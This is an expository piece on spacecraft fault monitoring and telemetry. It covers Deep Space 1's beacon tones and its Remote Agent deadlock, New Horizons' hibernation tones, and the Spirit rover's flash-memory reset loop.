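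These tests provide much less evidence about whether the software could recognize an emergency. The designers had aimed for at least 95% accuracy in selecting a tone under urgent conditions. The probe carried software to send the urgent tone when it entered standby, but the team never enabled that software. Controllers did command the probe to send the urgent tone, which tested the transmitter and the receiver but not the software's ability to diagnose a problem.

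The health monitoring had more trouble at first. It eventually covered 76 channels, including 35 for temperature and 22 for electrical power. The team first turned it on in February 1999, with limits just outside the highest and lowest values recorded since launch. Several channels went out of limits almost immediately. Many of the limits were in engineering units, such as degrees or volts, while the probe stored much of its data as raw sensor numbers. The team turned the monitoring off after a few hours and converted the limits.

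In March, the monitoring showed negative values from sensors that could produce only numbers from 0 to 255. The probe's main flight software stored these readings as if they could be negative. Values up to 127 came through correctly, but values from 128 to 255 appeared as −128 to −1. If both limits of a sensor's normal range were 128 or more, the team could subtract 256 from each. But no pair of limits worked for a range that included both 127 and 128, such as 100 to 150, because a rise from 127 to 128 looked like a fall to −128. The team had to write a new version of the Beacon Monitor software to get around the error.

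The new version began running in June with limits from the spacecraft's own engineers, but false alarms continued. Some occurred when readings really did go outside the limits, but only briefly. The software read the sensors once a second, much more often than the data reached the ground, so it detected events that the engineers had never seen. Separate records of the highest and lowest readings confirmed these events.

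Other false alarms came from navigation. To work out its position, the probe turned to photograph several targets, and each turn changed how sunlight fell on its panels and sensors. The engineers confirmed that the readings were outside their usual ranges but normal for these turns. The software had separate limits for manoeuvres, but it recognized a manoeuvre only while the thrusters were firing to change the probe's speed. In September, the team extended the definition to include turns and the settling time after them.

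ELMER monitored only ten sensors, all for temperature, because the probe had little spare memory. It raised three alarms during the main mission. Two were false alarms during navigation turns, and the third was still unexplained when DeCoste and colleagues wrote their report. Three alarms are too few to estimate how reliable learned limits are. The team had trained ELMER on data from the first four months of the flight and hoped that later data would remove the false alarms.

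The team that designed the technology declared it fully validated in July 1999, two months before sending up the correction for navigation turns. "Validated" meant that the parts worked together as intended. The mission had not yet relied on the tones to decide when to make contact.

### Why so many alarms are false

Even a monitor that is rarely wrong can produce mostly false alarms if real faults are rare. Suppose a spacecraft has a real fault on one day in 100, and its monitor catches every fault but also raises an alarm on 1% of healthy days.

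Over 10,000 days, there will be 100 days with a fault and 9,900 without. The monitor raises 100 true alarms and 99 false ones, so about half of its alarms are false. If faults occur on only one day in 1,000, the same monitor raises 10 true alarms and about 100 false ones. The monitor is no worse, but more than 90% of its alarms are now false because there are fewer real faults to find.

An alarm limit that seems strict enough for one channel may not be strict enough for a whole spacecraft, because each added channel is another chance of a false alarm. If each of 76 channels gave a false alarm on 1% of healthy days, independently of the others, at least one would do so on 53% of those days. If a real fault occurred on one day in 100, about 98% of the days with an alarm would be healthy. Both figures would probably be lower in practice, because one event, such as a turn, often disturbs many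 temperature sensors at once.

False alarms also use the antenna time that the tones are supposed to save. For the extended mission, the team had planned one eight-hour and one four-hour session a week, or 48 hours every four weeks. DeCoste and colleagues estimated that half-hour tone sessions could replace all the shorter sessions and perhaps half of the longer ones. This would cut the total to 18 hours and save $18,248. Four false alarms in those four weeks would cancel the saving if the team answered each with an extra eight-hour session.

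Graded tones make false alarms less disruptive, because the team can wait until the next planned session to respond to an "interesting" event. Only false alarms at the higher levels force the team to find an antenna quickly.

### Beacon software and fault protection

In the original design, the fault-protection monitors triggered the tones directly. About 18 months before launch, the project redesigned the flight software and separated tone selection from fault protection. Entering standby was still supposed to trigger the urgent tone, but the Beacon Monitor software now used its own limits to choose among the other three.

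The separation let the experimenters monitor any sensors they chose, but they later regretted the separation. The fault-protection monitors could combine several readings and apply conditions before identifying a fault, while the Beacon Monitor software mainly compared readings with high and low limits. It also used the same persistence setting for every channel, although some sensors are much noisier than others.

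Both papers recommend that future spacecraft fully integrate the two systems. DeCoste and colleagues add that the summaries should use the same detection methods as fault protection. Otherwise, the spacecraft might respond to a fault that its summary software had not detected, and the engineers would receive no episode explaining the response.

The redesign also left little time for testing. The project treated the Beacon Monitor software as non-essential, so before launch engineers checked only that it would not interfere with anything else. After launch, the software would not start until the team uploaded a corrected version.

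### Weekly tones from New Horizons

New Horizons, the probe that flew past Pluto in July 2015, put tones into regular use. It spent most of the journey in hibernation, with much of its equipment off to reduce wear and cost. SpaceNews reported in 2007 that it was the first mission to use hibernation and its tone beacon in routine operations. A "green" tone meant that all was well, and a "red" one meant that the spacecraft had detected a problem and needed help. *No Sleeping Back on Earth!*, a blog post by Stern, the mission's lead scientist, lists seven possible tones, from green through various shades of red.

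The design of New Horizons followed the approach that the Deep Space 1 team had recommended. *The New Horizons Spacecraft* (2007) describes a spacecraft launched with 126 fault-protection rules. When a rule detected a problem, it could run commands to correct it, send a tone, put the spacecraft into safe mode, or do several of these.

Some of the rules also calculated their limits from current conditions. To check for a fuel leak, the software calculated a volume from the tank's pressure and temperature and compared it with an earlier value. Pressure alone would be misleading because it also falls when a sealed tank cools.

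On Monday 7 July 2008, the weekly check found a red tone. According to SpaceRef's *NASA New Horizons Mission* (2008), the team contacted the spacecraft that evening and downloaded diagnostic data the next day. The tone had alerted the team to a problem, but they needed telemetry to learn that the main computer had become stuck in a software loop and reset itself. By Friday, the team had judged it safe to return the spacecraft to hibernation, although engineers were still looking for the cause of the loop three weeks later.

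Red tones remained rare. In *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning*, Bowman (2023) counts six during the main mission. Stern says New Horizons hibernated for about 250 weeks on the way to Pluto, so it sent roughly one red tone for every ten months of hibernation. It was still using the system in 2026, when it woke from its longest hibernation, which lasted 321 days. NASA (2026) reported that every weekly tone in that period had been green.

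### When no tone arrives

Deep Space 1's list of tone definitions included "no tone", which could mean that the beacon was off, that the antenna was not pointing at Earth, or that a fault had prevented transmission. Problems on the ground could also keep a tone from being received. During the tests, strong wind stopped the receiving antenna several times, and once the probe began transmitting before it had risen above the antenna's horizon.

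Because the probe sent a tone even when it was healthy, silence at a scheduled time was a sign that something had not gone to plan. A proposal for SIRTF, an infrared telescope that NASA later renamed Spitzer, used a single signal that meant the telescope needed help, so silence could mean either that the telescope was healthy or that it could not send the signal. An antenna would listen for this signal every two hours, in addition to the telescope's regular contact with Earth every 12 hours. This would reduce the longest wait for news of a problem from 12 hours to two without changing the telescope's radio.

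The drawback was that SIRTF would send nothing when it was healthy, but also when a fault had disabled its transmitter. Silence would be evidence against problems the telescope could report, but the ground could not rule out the most serious failures until the next full contact.

When the ground expects a tone, repeated silence is stronger evidence of a fault than a single silence. Suppose bad weather or another harmless problem hides 5% of a healthy spacecraft's tones. If the causes are unrelated, the ground would miss three tones in a row only once in 8,000 sets of three. Under the SIRTF plan, by contrast, five silent checks between full contacts would be no better evidence of a dead transmitter than one.

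Sherwood and colleagues note that a spacecraft may sometimes have more important work than confirming that it is well, so a missing tone can be acceptable for a while but becomes a problem after some number of days. Operators on the ground therefore have to consider both how long the silence has lasted and which tones came before it. A day of silence may be harmless after a long run of nominal tones, but after an important tone it could mean that the reported problem has become worse.

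Silence between two computers on the same spacecraft can be just as ambiguous. On 4 July 2015, ten days before New Horizons reached Pluto, its main computer was compressing data while also writing the commands for the flyby into permanent memory. It could not keep up with both, and its heartbeat signal stopped. As Bowman recounts, fault protection worked as designed, handing control to the backup computer and putting the spacecraft into safe mode. Controllers lost contact for 77 minutes.

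The main computer was healthy but overloaded. The team switched back to it for the flyby and started the main sequence of observations on schedule on 7 July. They lost almost three days of earlier activities to the interruption, none of them among the mission's highest scientific priorities.

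## Deep Space 1: the Remote Agent and its deadlock

The software controlling Deep Space 1 still looked healthy after it had stopped carrying out its plan. New Horizons had the opposite problem 16 years later, when a heartbeat stopped although the computer was healthy.

That software was the Remote Agent, an early AI system that NASA's Ames Research Center developed with JPL. It controlled much of Deep Space 1 for 29 hours from 17 May 1999 and for another six hours on 21 May. The probe was then more than 96 million kilometres from Earth, according to NASA, so a radio signal took over five minutes each way.

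Controllers normally send a spacecraft a list of timed commands, but they gave the Remote Agent goals instead. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists the only two goals for this flight, which were to spend an hour a day working out the probe's position and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

### Planner, executive and Livingstone

The agent had three main parts. The planner turned the goals into a schedule that obeyed the probe's operating rules. For example, the camera had to point at an asteroid to photograph it, and it could not take pictures while the engine was thrusting. A plan contained only 15 to 25 activities, but the planner took 50 to 90 minutes to produce one on the probe's slow processor.

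The executive carried out the plan by breaking each activity into commands, sending them to the ordinary flight software and checking that they had worked. Plans gave a range of times for each activity, so a small delay would not ruin the rest of the plan.

The third part, Livingstone, estimated the condition of each piece of hardware. If a device failed, the executive requested a repair from Livingstone, such as resetting the device or repeating a command. If no repair worked, the executive abandoned the plan, put the probe into a safe waiting state and requested a new plan from the planner that used only working equipment. Conventional fault protection would usually have stopped at the safe state and waited for human instructions.

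### Telling a failed device from a failed sensor

Livingstone used model-based diagnosis. Its developers described how each component behaves in each of its possible modes, rather than writing a rule for every symptom, and general-purpose software used those descriptions to diagnose faults from the readings. A power switch, for example, could be on, off, stuck on or stuck off. The switch model also included an "unknown" mode that was consistent with any reading, so Livingstone could infer that a switch had failed even in a way nobody had foreseen.

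Livingstone received a copy of every command the executive sent and used the models to predict the next sensor readings. If the actual readings differed, it searched for the most likely combination of modes that would explain them.

Suppose the executive commands a switch to cut the power to a device, and the switch's position sensor still reads "on". Either the switch or the sensor could be stuck. A second sensor, which measures the current flowing to the device, can settle the question:

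| Position sensor | Current sensor | Explanation with one failure | Explanation with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Current flowing | The switch is stuck on. | The switch is off, but both sensors are wrong. |
| On | No current | The position sensor is stuck. | The switch is stuck on, and the current sensor is wrong. |

If each component fails once in 1,000 uses, independently of the others, an explanation that needs one failure is about 1,000 times as likely as one that needs two. Without the current sensor, the stuck switch and the stuck position sensor would be equally likely, and the Remote Agent could not tell by reasoning alone which had occurred.

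Livingstone did not always need to identify the exact fault. If the probe drifted out of position in a certain way, Livingstone could infer that one of two thruster valves had stuck closed, but not which one. Switching to a different way of controlling the thrusters would compensate for either. The developers deliberately left out of the models any distinction that would not change the response.

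### What the agent reported

The Remote Agent sent a message to Earth whenever something significant happened. There were four kinds:

- planning events, such as the planner starting, making progress or finishing
- execution events, such as the start of a plan or of one of its steps
- changes in the inferred state of a component, such as a valve going from normal to possibly stuck
- copies of messages that the agent's parts exchanged with one another and with the rest of the flight software.

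The agent's parts also sent heartbeats, which appeared in the probe's ordinary telemetry.

All this took an average of only ten bits per second. The probe could send about 4,000 at the time, according to Nayak, Bernard and colleagues in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*. Event-based telemetry uses little bandwidth because it reports only changes. But many of the messages make sense only to someone who has received the earlier ones.

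Controllers needed these messages because they no longer knew exactly what the probe should be doing at each moment. A drop in current might mean that a device had failed or that the agent had turned it off as planned. In *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, a design paper written before the flight, Pell, Sawyer and colleagues expected operators to want full plans and diagnostic logs at first. As operators grew more confident, they might accept a summary of activities and eventually just a report that all was well. If an anomaly occurred, the agent would prioritize diagnostic data over scientific data, and it could use the urgency tones to request help between scheduled contacts.

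### The duplicate planner and the plot of its effort

The experiment team built several tools to interpret the messages. One, called Stanley, showed the probe's hardware as a diagram, with working parts in blue or green and permanent failures in red. The telemetry included only part of Livingstone's estimate, so a second copy of Livingstone on Earth computed the rest.

The spacecraft's operators also had a duplicate of the planner, connected to a test computer that ran the same flight software as the probe. They were less comfortable with the planner than with the agent's other parts, and the duplicate let them see in advance what the onboard planner was likely to do.

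A graph showed how hard the planner was working. The horizontal axis counted the options it had tried, and the vertical axis counted the decisions in the plan so far. The line rose along a diagonal as long as every choice worked, but fell below it when the planner reached a dead end and had to undo some decisions and try others. A planner that kept doing this would probably run out of time.

On 17 May, the line for the first plan was well below the line from the previous day's test, although the team believed the conditions were practically identical. The planner still produced a correct plan. The team later found that the file of target asteroids on the probe differed from the one on the test computer, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem.

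Bernard and colleagues present this as evidence that the planner could cope with late changes. They also admit that their own discomfort at the time resembled the objections of people who distrusted autonomous software. Both runs ended in a valid plan, so a message that the plan was complete would not have revealed the difference between them, which showed only in the record of the planning effort.

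### The engine that did not stop

An unrelated anomaly had already put the probe into safe mode on 6 May, and recovery took about a week. This left one week for the Remote Agent instead of three, so the managers skipped an easier 12-hour trial and went straight to a two-day run.

Telemetry confirmed the start at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May. The agent made its first plan and then dealt with a simulated failure, in which false readings made the camera's power switch appear stuck on. After trying several times to turn the camera off, it made a new plan that left the camera on. It then photographed asteroids and started the ion engine.

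At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that the agent had not commanded the engine to stop. The hardware was working and the probe was in no apparent danger. The agent's messages immediately showed that the software was still running, that it had not aborted the plan, and that it had not merely failed to send one command. The agent had stopped executing the plan in a way nobody had anticipated.

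The executive could still accept simple commands from Earth, so the team used them to request more information. SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), which carries a JPL statement, reports that controllers halted the experiment at 4:10 p.m., about nine hours after the first sign of trouble. The agent had met about 70% of its test objectives. By late afternoon the team had found the cause of the problem.

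Accounts differ on how much the agent contributed to the diagnosis. In JPL's press release *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), one of the agent's developers said it had provided a list of possible reasons for the bug. Bernard and colleagues' technical report, which seems more reliable, describes people working from the detailed telemetry and the answers to their queries.

### Two threads waiting for each other

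The error was in the executive, which ran many threads, or sequences of instructions that take turns on the same processor. Two of them had to exchange signals. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain how the exchange could fail:

1. The first thread checks a counter to see whether a signal has arrived since it last looked. None has, so it decides to wait for one.
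2. Before it begins to wait, the second thread takes its turn and sends the signal. The counter goes up, but the first thread has already checked it.
3. The first thread begins to wait for a signal that has already come and gone.
4. The second thread waits for a reply, which the first thread will send only after it wakes.

Neither thread can ever continue, a situation called a deadlock. The programmers could have prevented it by putting the check and the wait inside a "critical section", a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt.

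The failure could occur only if the second thread acted in the brief gap between the check and the wait. According to JPL, the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it. Even that many runs can miss a rare error. An error that occurs in one run out of 1,000 has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 3,000 independent runs.

Threads may also have taken their turns in a different order on Earth than in flight, because that order depends on what else the computer is doing and testers could not control it. Havelund and colleagues think this explains why the deadlock appeared within a day in space after never appearing on the ground.

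### Why a heartbeat could not reveal the deadlock

A deadlock stops only the threads that are waiting for each other. The rest of the Remote Agent kept working, so its heartbeats could continue too. Those heartbeats would have been accurate, but they didn't measure whether the plan was moving forward.

The missing engine command did reveal the problem, because the plan set a time by which it should have happened. The team had prepared a file of predicted events so that the right engineers would be on duty for each one. Without a prediction, the hours after the engine started would have looked like a long, normal burn.

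Progress checks have drawbacks that heartbeats do not. The times in the agent's plans were flexible, so a strict deadline would cause false alarms and a loose one would delay detecting a real stall. Knowing that a step is late also helps little in finding the cause, which took most of a day in this case.

The check also has to run in a part of the system that a stall cannot affect. The executive was designed to enter its waiting state and request a new plan after a missed deadline, but on 18 May it did neither, and people on Earth noticed the delay. This is a problem for Pell and colleagues' proposal to reduce reporting gradually, because an agent can send extra data about an anomaly only if some working part of it has detected one. If operators had agreed to receive only a report that all was well, they might have learned much later that the plan had stopped.

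### Stopping the agent from outside

Controllers could end the run without the executive's cooperation. A small program in the main flight software passed every message between the Remote Agent and the rest of the probe. A single command, from Earth or the probe's fault protection, could make this program cut off the agent's communications and then shut it down. Nayak and colleagues write that this arrangement was important in convincing the Deep Space 1 managers that they could easily take back control.

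It also reduced the number of dangers to test for. The agent could still harm the probe by sending a bad command or by using too much memory, processing time or transmission capacity. To check for bad commands, engineers reviewed the commands from normal runs, and software checked them against the flight rules. To test the effects of excessive resource use, the team made the agent run a script that used up those resources.

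The team set the agent to react to a fault slightly sooner than the probe's ordinary fault protection would. If it did not fix the fault in time, fault protection would shut the agent down and take over. The deadlock did not trigger this backup, presumably because no hardware had failed.

### An error of the same form, found in 1997

Two years before the flight, Havelund's group at Ames had used SPIN, a model checker, to find an error of exactly the same form in another part of the executive. An ordinary test runs a program with whatever timing happens to occur. A model checker takes a simplified model of the program and explores every order in which the threads could take their turns, so it doesn't rely on chance to reach a rare ordering.

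Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, mostly because the researchers had to simplify the program and translate it by hand. Each check then took 20 seconds or less. The researchers found five errors, and the developers agreed that testing would probably have missed them. One was in a thread that compared the agent's records with the probe's actual state. The thread checked whether anything had changed, then waited for the next change, so it missed any change that arrived between these two steps. The researchers recommended putting both steps in a critical section.

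After this study ended, the developers wrote the code that later failed in flight, and nobody ran the model checker on it. The group had set out in 1997 to evaluate the checking method, and had neither the task nor the resources to check the whole executive.

After the deadlock, the group tested whether their methods could have caught it. They gave themselves a weekend and had no contact with the people who had debugged the agent. Some of them picked out about 700 questionable lines of code and passed these to colleagues without saying what they suspected. By Sunday, the colleagues had built a model, and the checker had found the deadlock.

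This is good evidence that model checking can quickly confirm such an error once someone has narrowed the search, but weaker evidence that it would have found the error in the complete program. The group had heard that the failure involved communication between two processes, and people on both sides of the exercise recognized the pattern from 1997.

### The second run and the lost message

The experiment team wrote a patch for the deadlock and designed a six-hour run to cover the remaining objectives. They tested both overnight, in about ten hours. The Deep Space 1 managers approved the run but refused to send the patch to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough. They considered the deadlock very unlikely to recur in six hours, and the team prepared a procedure for meeting most of the objectives if it did.

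The decision to fly with a known error followed the policy of the previous months. Every correction changed software that had already passed several rounds of tests, and there was no longer time to repeat them all. The board that reviewed proposed changes to the agent had turned down six of the last ten. It often preferred to keep a known bug and plan the flight to avoid triggering it.

The second run began at 7:15 a.m. on Friday 21 May. The agent handled three more simulated failures. It restarted an electronics unit that had stopped responding, recognized that a faulty reading came from the sensor, not the device, and switched thrusters when one appeared to be stuck off.

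A real failure occurred when the agent tried to start the ion engine. A message about the engine's condition was lost between the flight software and the agent. Without this confirmation, the agent stopped sending the startup commands, and its estimate of the engine's state became wrong. Nayak and colleagues, writing within weeks of the flight, could say only that some supporting software had failed to confirm the change in the engine's state. Bernard and colleagues later identified a lost message, but nobody discovered why it was lost.

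The mismatch was harmless, and the agent completed its remaining objectives. But it could have lasted as long as the engine's condition stayed the same, because nothing would have prompted a new message. Bernard and colleagues write that periodic refreshes, in which the flight software repeats the current values even if unchanged, would have avoided the problem.

Suppose one message in 1,000 disappears at random. If the flight software reports each change only once, one change in 1,000 leaves the agent with a wrong estimate, possibly for hours. If it also repeats every value once a minute, the next copy corrects the mistake. An error lasts longer than a minute only if two messages in a row disappear, which happens to one change in a million. The drawback is a steady flow of messages that usually contain nothing new. The team had known the agent was vulnerable to lost messages but considered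 protection against them outside the scope of the experiment.

The agent met all of its test objectives over the two runs. The team had planned the four simulated failures, all of which involved hardware that Livingstone had models of. The two real failures, the deadlock and the lost message, were in the software and its connections, which those models did not describe.

### Missing packets on the ground

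Lost messages also misled people on Earth. A display called ExecView showed the plan as timelines and coloured each activity by whether it was still to come, under way, complete or overdue. Its developers had originally built it to debug the executive and had not designed it to handle missing telemetry packets. When packets went missing during the flight, ExecView showed some false conclusions about the state of the plan.

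In event-based telemetry, if the message that a turn has finished never arrives, the display keeps showing the turn as under way and eventually as overdue. It would look the same if the executive had deadlocked. Anyone who relies on late events to detect a stall therefore has to rule out a lost message first.

The packets were numbered consecutively. If packet 43 arrived straight after packet 41, a second display, PacketView, marked the gap in a different colour. A lost packet leaves no gap in the numbers until a later one arrives, so PacketView also showed how much time had passed since the last packet was received.

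## The Spirit rover: a memory fault missing from routine telemetry

The Deep Space 1 team lost a few packets of telemetry during its test. In January 2004, the team operating NASA's Mars rover Spirit lost almost all telemetry from the rover for two days. They had to work out its condition from brief signals, many of which carried no data.

The fullest account is *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, by Reeves and Neilson, two of the engineers involved. Reeves was the architect of the rover's software, and Neilson had led work on its fault protection.

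Spirit had two radios. One reached Earth directly, either through a fast high-gain antenna that had to point at Earth or through a slower low-gain antenna that did not. The other, a UHF radio, relayed data through two Mars orbiters, Odyssey and Mars Global Surveyor. The team scheduled most communication sessions in advance, and the rover switched itself on for each one. The team could also command a "beep", a short carrier signal with no data, sent through the low-gain antenna.

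### Four sols with little data

The trouble began on 21 January, the rover's 18th sol, or Martian day. A morning communication session with Earth started on time but cut out at 9:16 local time, 14 minutes early. The team blamed bad weather at the ground station in Australia, and did so again when an expected beep did not arrive. At 12:45 they commanded a beep and received it on time. This meant that Spirit could still receive commands, and that fault protection had not changed the rate at which the rover accepted them, as it would have done after certain serious faults.

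A session through the high-gain antenna then failed, and the team suspected the antenna was pointing the wrong way. But a UHF session through Odyssey also failed later that afternoon, and the UHF antenna does not need to be pointed.

At 1:45 on sol 19, Mars Global Surveyor picked up Spirit's UHF signal on schedule, but for 2 minutes and 20 seconds the signal carried only a repeating filler code. Spaceflight Now's *Reconstructing Spirit's hopeful road to recovery* (2004) quotes the mission manager Jennifer Trosper, who compared the situation to a radio that was on when "nobody was home". The rover's clock and radio were evidently working, but the software had given the radio nothing to send.

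That afternoon the team sent the command at 7.8125 bits per second, the slow rate that fault protection selects after a major fault, and received a beep. The beep carried no data, but it showed that the receiver was set to that rate. Some fault response must have changed the rate since the previous afternoon.

Four responses could have done so, and none of them seemed to fit:

- A failed clock was unlikely, because the rover had transmitted on time at 1:45.
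- The response to a long silence from Earth was not due to run until the next sol.
- A low-power response would have scheduled a session for 11:00, and the team had heard nothing then.
- A fault in the direct radio link, which the engineers called an "X-band fault", would not explain why the UHF sessions had failed.

Repeated resets of the computer could explain the trouble with both radios, but a reset does not change the command rate.

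On sol 20, Spirit began a session by itself at 9:55, transmitting at 10 bits per second. The session lasted ten minutes and delivered one garbled packet, which at first seemed to date from 2053. The packet was useless, but the session's time and data rate convinced the team that the X-band response had run.

They then commanded more sessions. One delivered the same telemetry over and over. The next, at 11:50, ran its full length and showed that the computer had reset many times. The resets also explained the X-band fault. After an unexpected reset, the software no longer had the position of the high-gain antenna. It could not aim the antenna for the next session, so it declared a fault and changed the command rate.

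The telemetry also showed warmer electronics and a lower battery charge than the team had predicted, which suggested that Spirit had stayed on overnight. A solar-powered rover cannot do that for long. The team commanded a shutdown, and the signal stopped when it should have. To check, they commanded a beep fifty minutes later. Spirit sent it, which it could not have done if it had shut down.

### How deleted files used up the memory

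Spirit stored its data as files in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. Each time the computer started, a commercial file-system program built a map of those files in RAM, the computer's working memory.

The map did not shrink when the team deleted files, because the program marked each deleted file's entry as available for reuse but kept its place in the map. The map's size in memory therefore depended on the largest number of files each directory had ever held. A directory that had once held 1,000 files and now held ten would still take up as much RAM as it had with 1,000.

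Spirit had been accumulating files since its launch, seven months before it landed. Engineers had replaced its software during the flight, but directories from the old version were still in flash memory. According to *The trouble with Rover is revealed* (Wilson, 2004), the team sent a program to delete them on sol 15, but only one of its two parts arrived. They planned to resend the other part on sol 19, but the fault occurred on sol 18.

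The failure then developed in four steps:

1. The map outgrew its original 256 kilobytes, and the file-system program took more from the computer's free memory, 256 kilobytes at a time. The engineers should have set the program to forbid this or at least limit it. Free memory was normally just over four megabytes, enough for about 16 of these blocks.
2. Free memory ran out while a task, one of the programs running on the computer, was creating a file. With the right setting, the operation would have failed with an error. Because of a second wrong setting, the operating system silently suspended the task.
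3. A health monitor that looked for suspended tasks found this one and reset the computer.
4. The computer restarted, rebuilt the map and used up the memory again. The next attempt to create a file suspended another task, which led to another reset.

On sol 18, an instrument test triggered the fault by creating a large batch of files that recorded a motor's movements. Communication could also trigger it, because for every session the software wrote a file listing the stored data. That file caused a reset during the afternoon UHF session. Beeps did not need this file, so they got through on sol 18 when full sessions failed.

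### Resets 15, 15 and 60 minutes apart

Spirit's designers had planned for an error that recurred at every restart. If the software found a severe error while starting up, it waited before the next reset, for 15 minutes the first time, 15 minutes the second and an hour the third, then repeated the pattern. The rover could receive commands and transmit during these delays, which gave people on Earth a chance to intervene. A signal can take up to 44 minutes to travel to Mars and back, so a 15-minute delay is often too short for controllers to respond to what they receive. An hour is long enough for the round trip but may leave them little time to decide what to do.

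The resets still interrupted most sessions. One cycle of delays lasted 90 minutes. A 30-minute session could not fit into a 15-minute gap, and it fit into the one-hour gap only if it began in the first half, so a session that began at a random moment had a one-in-three chance of finishing. The successful session at 11:50 on sol 20 happened to fall within a one-hour gap. Resets also cut off some of the commands that the team sent that afternoon.

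At three resets every 90 minutes, the computer would restart 48 times a day. Rayl (2004), in *Spirit is "In Recovery"*, reports more than 125 resets in total.

Spirit kept more than one copy of its software and alternated between them at each reset, in case one was damaged. Switching copies could not help with this fault, because every copy read the same files and ran out of memory in the same way. NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023) examined 55 major software failures in aerospace and found that rebooting was effective in only 2% of them, or about one case. That figure probably understates how useful reboots are, because a fault that a reboot clears seldom becomes a major failure.

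### How the fault disabled reporting

The memory request failed while the task held a lock, which prevents two tasks from changing the file system at once. A suspended task cannot release its lock, so every other task that needed the file system had to wait, much like the deadlocked threads in the Remote Agent. This had three effects:

- The software could not read stored data. Earth received only measurements made during a session, with none of the history that might have explained the failure.
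- The task that supplied the radio with new telemetry stopped, and the transmitter kept sending the last frame (a fixed-size block of data) in its buffer. In one session the team received 11 complete frames, all identical.
- The shutdown routine waited for the file system to become idle. It had no time limit, so the rover stayed on and drained its battery.

In that session the radio link worked and every frame was complete, so a check that only counted frames would have found nothing wrong.

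The best account of the failure was in storage that nobody could read until the rover recovered. Roger Klemm, a data management engineer at JPL, told Wilson that the team then found a log on the rover that documented the problem step by step, up to the memory request that failed. Unlike NEAR's recordings, which a power cut had erased, Spirit's survived, but investigators could not have retrieved them if the rover had been lost. In its current design principles, JPL (2025) tells missions to ensure that investigators will have the data they need even if the spacecraft is lost.

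### A command that did not need the failed software

Live measurements sometimes reached Earth but stored ones never did, which was a clue to the fault. Software damage was unlikely because different copies of the software failed in the same way. The remaining candidates were the flash memory and the programs that used it. According to Trosper, the lead software architect had a hunch that the trouble began during startup, when the computer mounted the flash file system (made it available for use).

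Spirit had a command to skip that step by putting the rover into "crippled mode", an idea from the earlier Mars Pathfinder mission. The rover's hardware processed the command without any software and set a bit in a register, a small piece of memory that the software checked whenever it started. If the bit was set, the software left the flash memory alone and created an empty file system in RAM under the same name. Other programs found their files by that name, so they worked as usual. The empty file system needed only a small map, so memory no longer ran out.

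The team could not delete the files because the file system was locked, and the normal shutdown command relied on a routine that was stuck. They needed a change that would survive a reset and take effect before the software mounted the flash memory. The register met both conditions, but it depended on the first part of the startup software, so it would not have helped if that had failed too.

On sol 21, the team sent the command repeatedly between 8:30 and 11:08. They heard nothing at 9:35, when Spirit had a session scheduled, but received a signal at 11:00, the time set by the low-power response. From this they could infer, before they had any telemetry, that the battery had run down overnight.

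Later details showed that the software had detected the low battery and tried to shut the rover down, but this attempt had failed like the others. A separate battery control board had then disconnected the batteries. The rover stayed off until sunlight on its panels switched it on at 8:57.

At 11:08 the team commanded a reset, and this time the software started properly. They then commanded a shutdown and requested two beeps from the rover. Neither arrived, which confirmed that it was off. Spirit's twin, Opportunity, was due to land within 12 hours.

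Reeves and Neilson think it helped that the rover was responsible for starting contact, and that its fault responses tried to make contact at distinctive times. Even when the data did not get through, the time of an attempt indicated which response had run. They also write that the mission might well have been lost without crippled mode.

The register lost its contents whenever the power went off, so the team had to resend the command each morning. On sol 27 they deleted the files left over from the old software, about a thousand according to Wilson, and the computer restarted normally. Some of the remaining data were corrupted, and the engineers were not yet sure the flash hardware was sound. On sol 32 they erased the memory in small sections, checking after each one that the copies of the rover's software were intact. Scientific work resumed the next sol.

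Opportunity later had trouble with its own flash memory. JPL's *Opportunity Working in No Flash Mode for Now* describes how the rover kept driving and making observations using only RAM, although it could not keep data overnight.

### The free-memory readings

Spirit had been measuring its free memory and sending the figures to Earth since launch, but nobody examined them until after the failure. There were separate problems with the choice of signals, their delivery and the attention people gave them.

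The team had chosen to track the files and the space they took up in flash memory. The software developers believed that flash capacity was the only limit on storage and that a cap of 8,192 stored data products would limit the number of files. Klemm's data management team knew that the directories imposed their own limit, but had not allowed for directories left over from the old software. Deleting files freed flash memory but no RAM, so the tracked figures could improve without making failure any less likely.

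JPL also had a rule that programs must not allocate memory after startup. If every program had followed it, the map could not have used up the free memory during operations. JPL enforced the rule for its own software but not for the commercial file system.

The free-memory readings did not reach engineers because they were in a format that did not feed into the normal analysis tools. Only a few members of the software team knew they existed. The readings were also too infrequent for engineers to work out afterwards when each block of memory had been used up.

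Even so, people could have noticed the problem before it occurred on Mars. In one operational rehearsal on the ground, telemetry showed free memory declining. The software team did not analyse the readings during the test or in the review that followed, because other work had a higher priority. Some developers knew that the file system could take extra memory, and they had planned to study how much it used before choosing the final settings, but they never finished the study. The file system also took up memory temporarily and then released it, so developers and testers had become used to seeing the amount of free memory fall.

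The rehearsal did not expose the fault because it ended before the memory ran out. The longest rehearsal lasted ten days, according to Rayl, and Spirit failed on its 18th sol. A ten-day test could not have reproduced the failure under the same conditions, but the trend in free memory could have given warning of it.

NASA's summary of the lessons from Spirit recommends "providing downlinked data on system resources", but this covers only part of the problem because the rover was already sending such data. NASA's *Links to Software Design Principles* addresses the problem better by recommending "timely visibility" into the use of computing resources.

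The team permanently raised the priority of the free-memory readings and began to monitor them on both rovers. If free memory fell to 800 kilobytes, enough for about three more blocks, the team would stop all scientific and engineering activities.

New software in April 2004 removed the entries for deleted files at startup. It also entered crippled mode automatically after repeated resets, and it no longer waited indefinitely for the file system before shutting down. Reeves and Neilson call a limit on the file system's memory the correct solution, but the team did not add one because nobody knew how the software would behave at the limit, and testing it would have delayed the update on a rover with a limited life.

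### A similar fault on Curiosity

Curiosity, a later Mars rover, had a similar failure in February 2013. JPL's *Computer Swap on Curiosity Rover* (2013) reports that the rover communicated at every scheduled session for a day but sent only its current status, not recorded data. The status reports showed that the computer had not gone to sleep on schedule.

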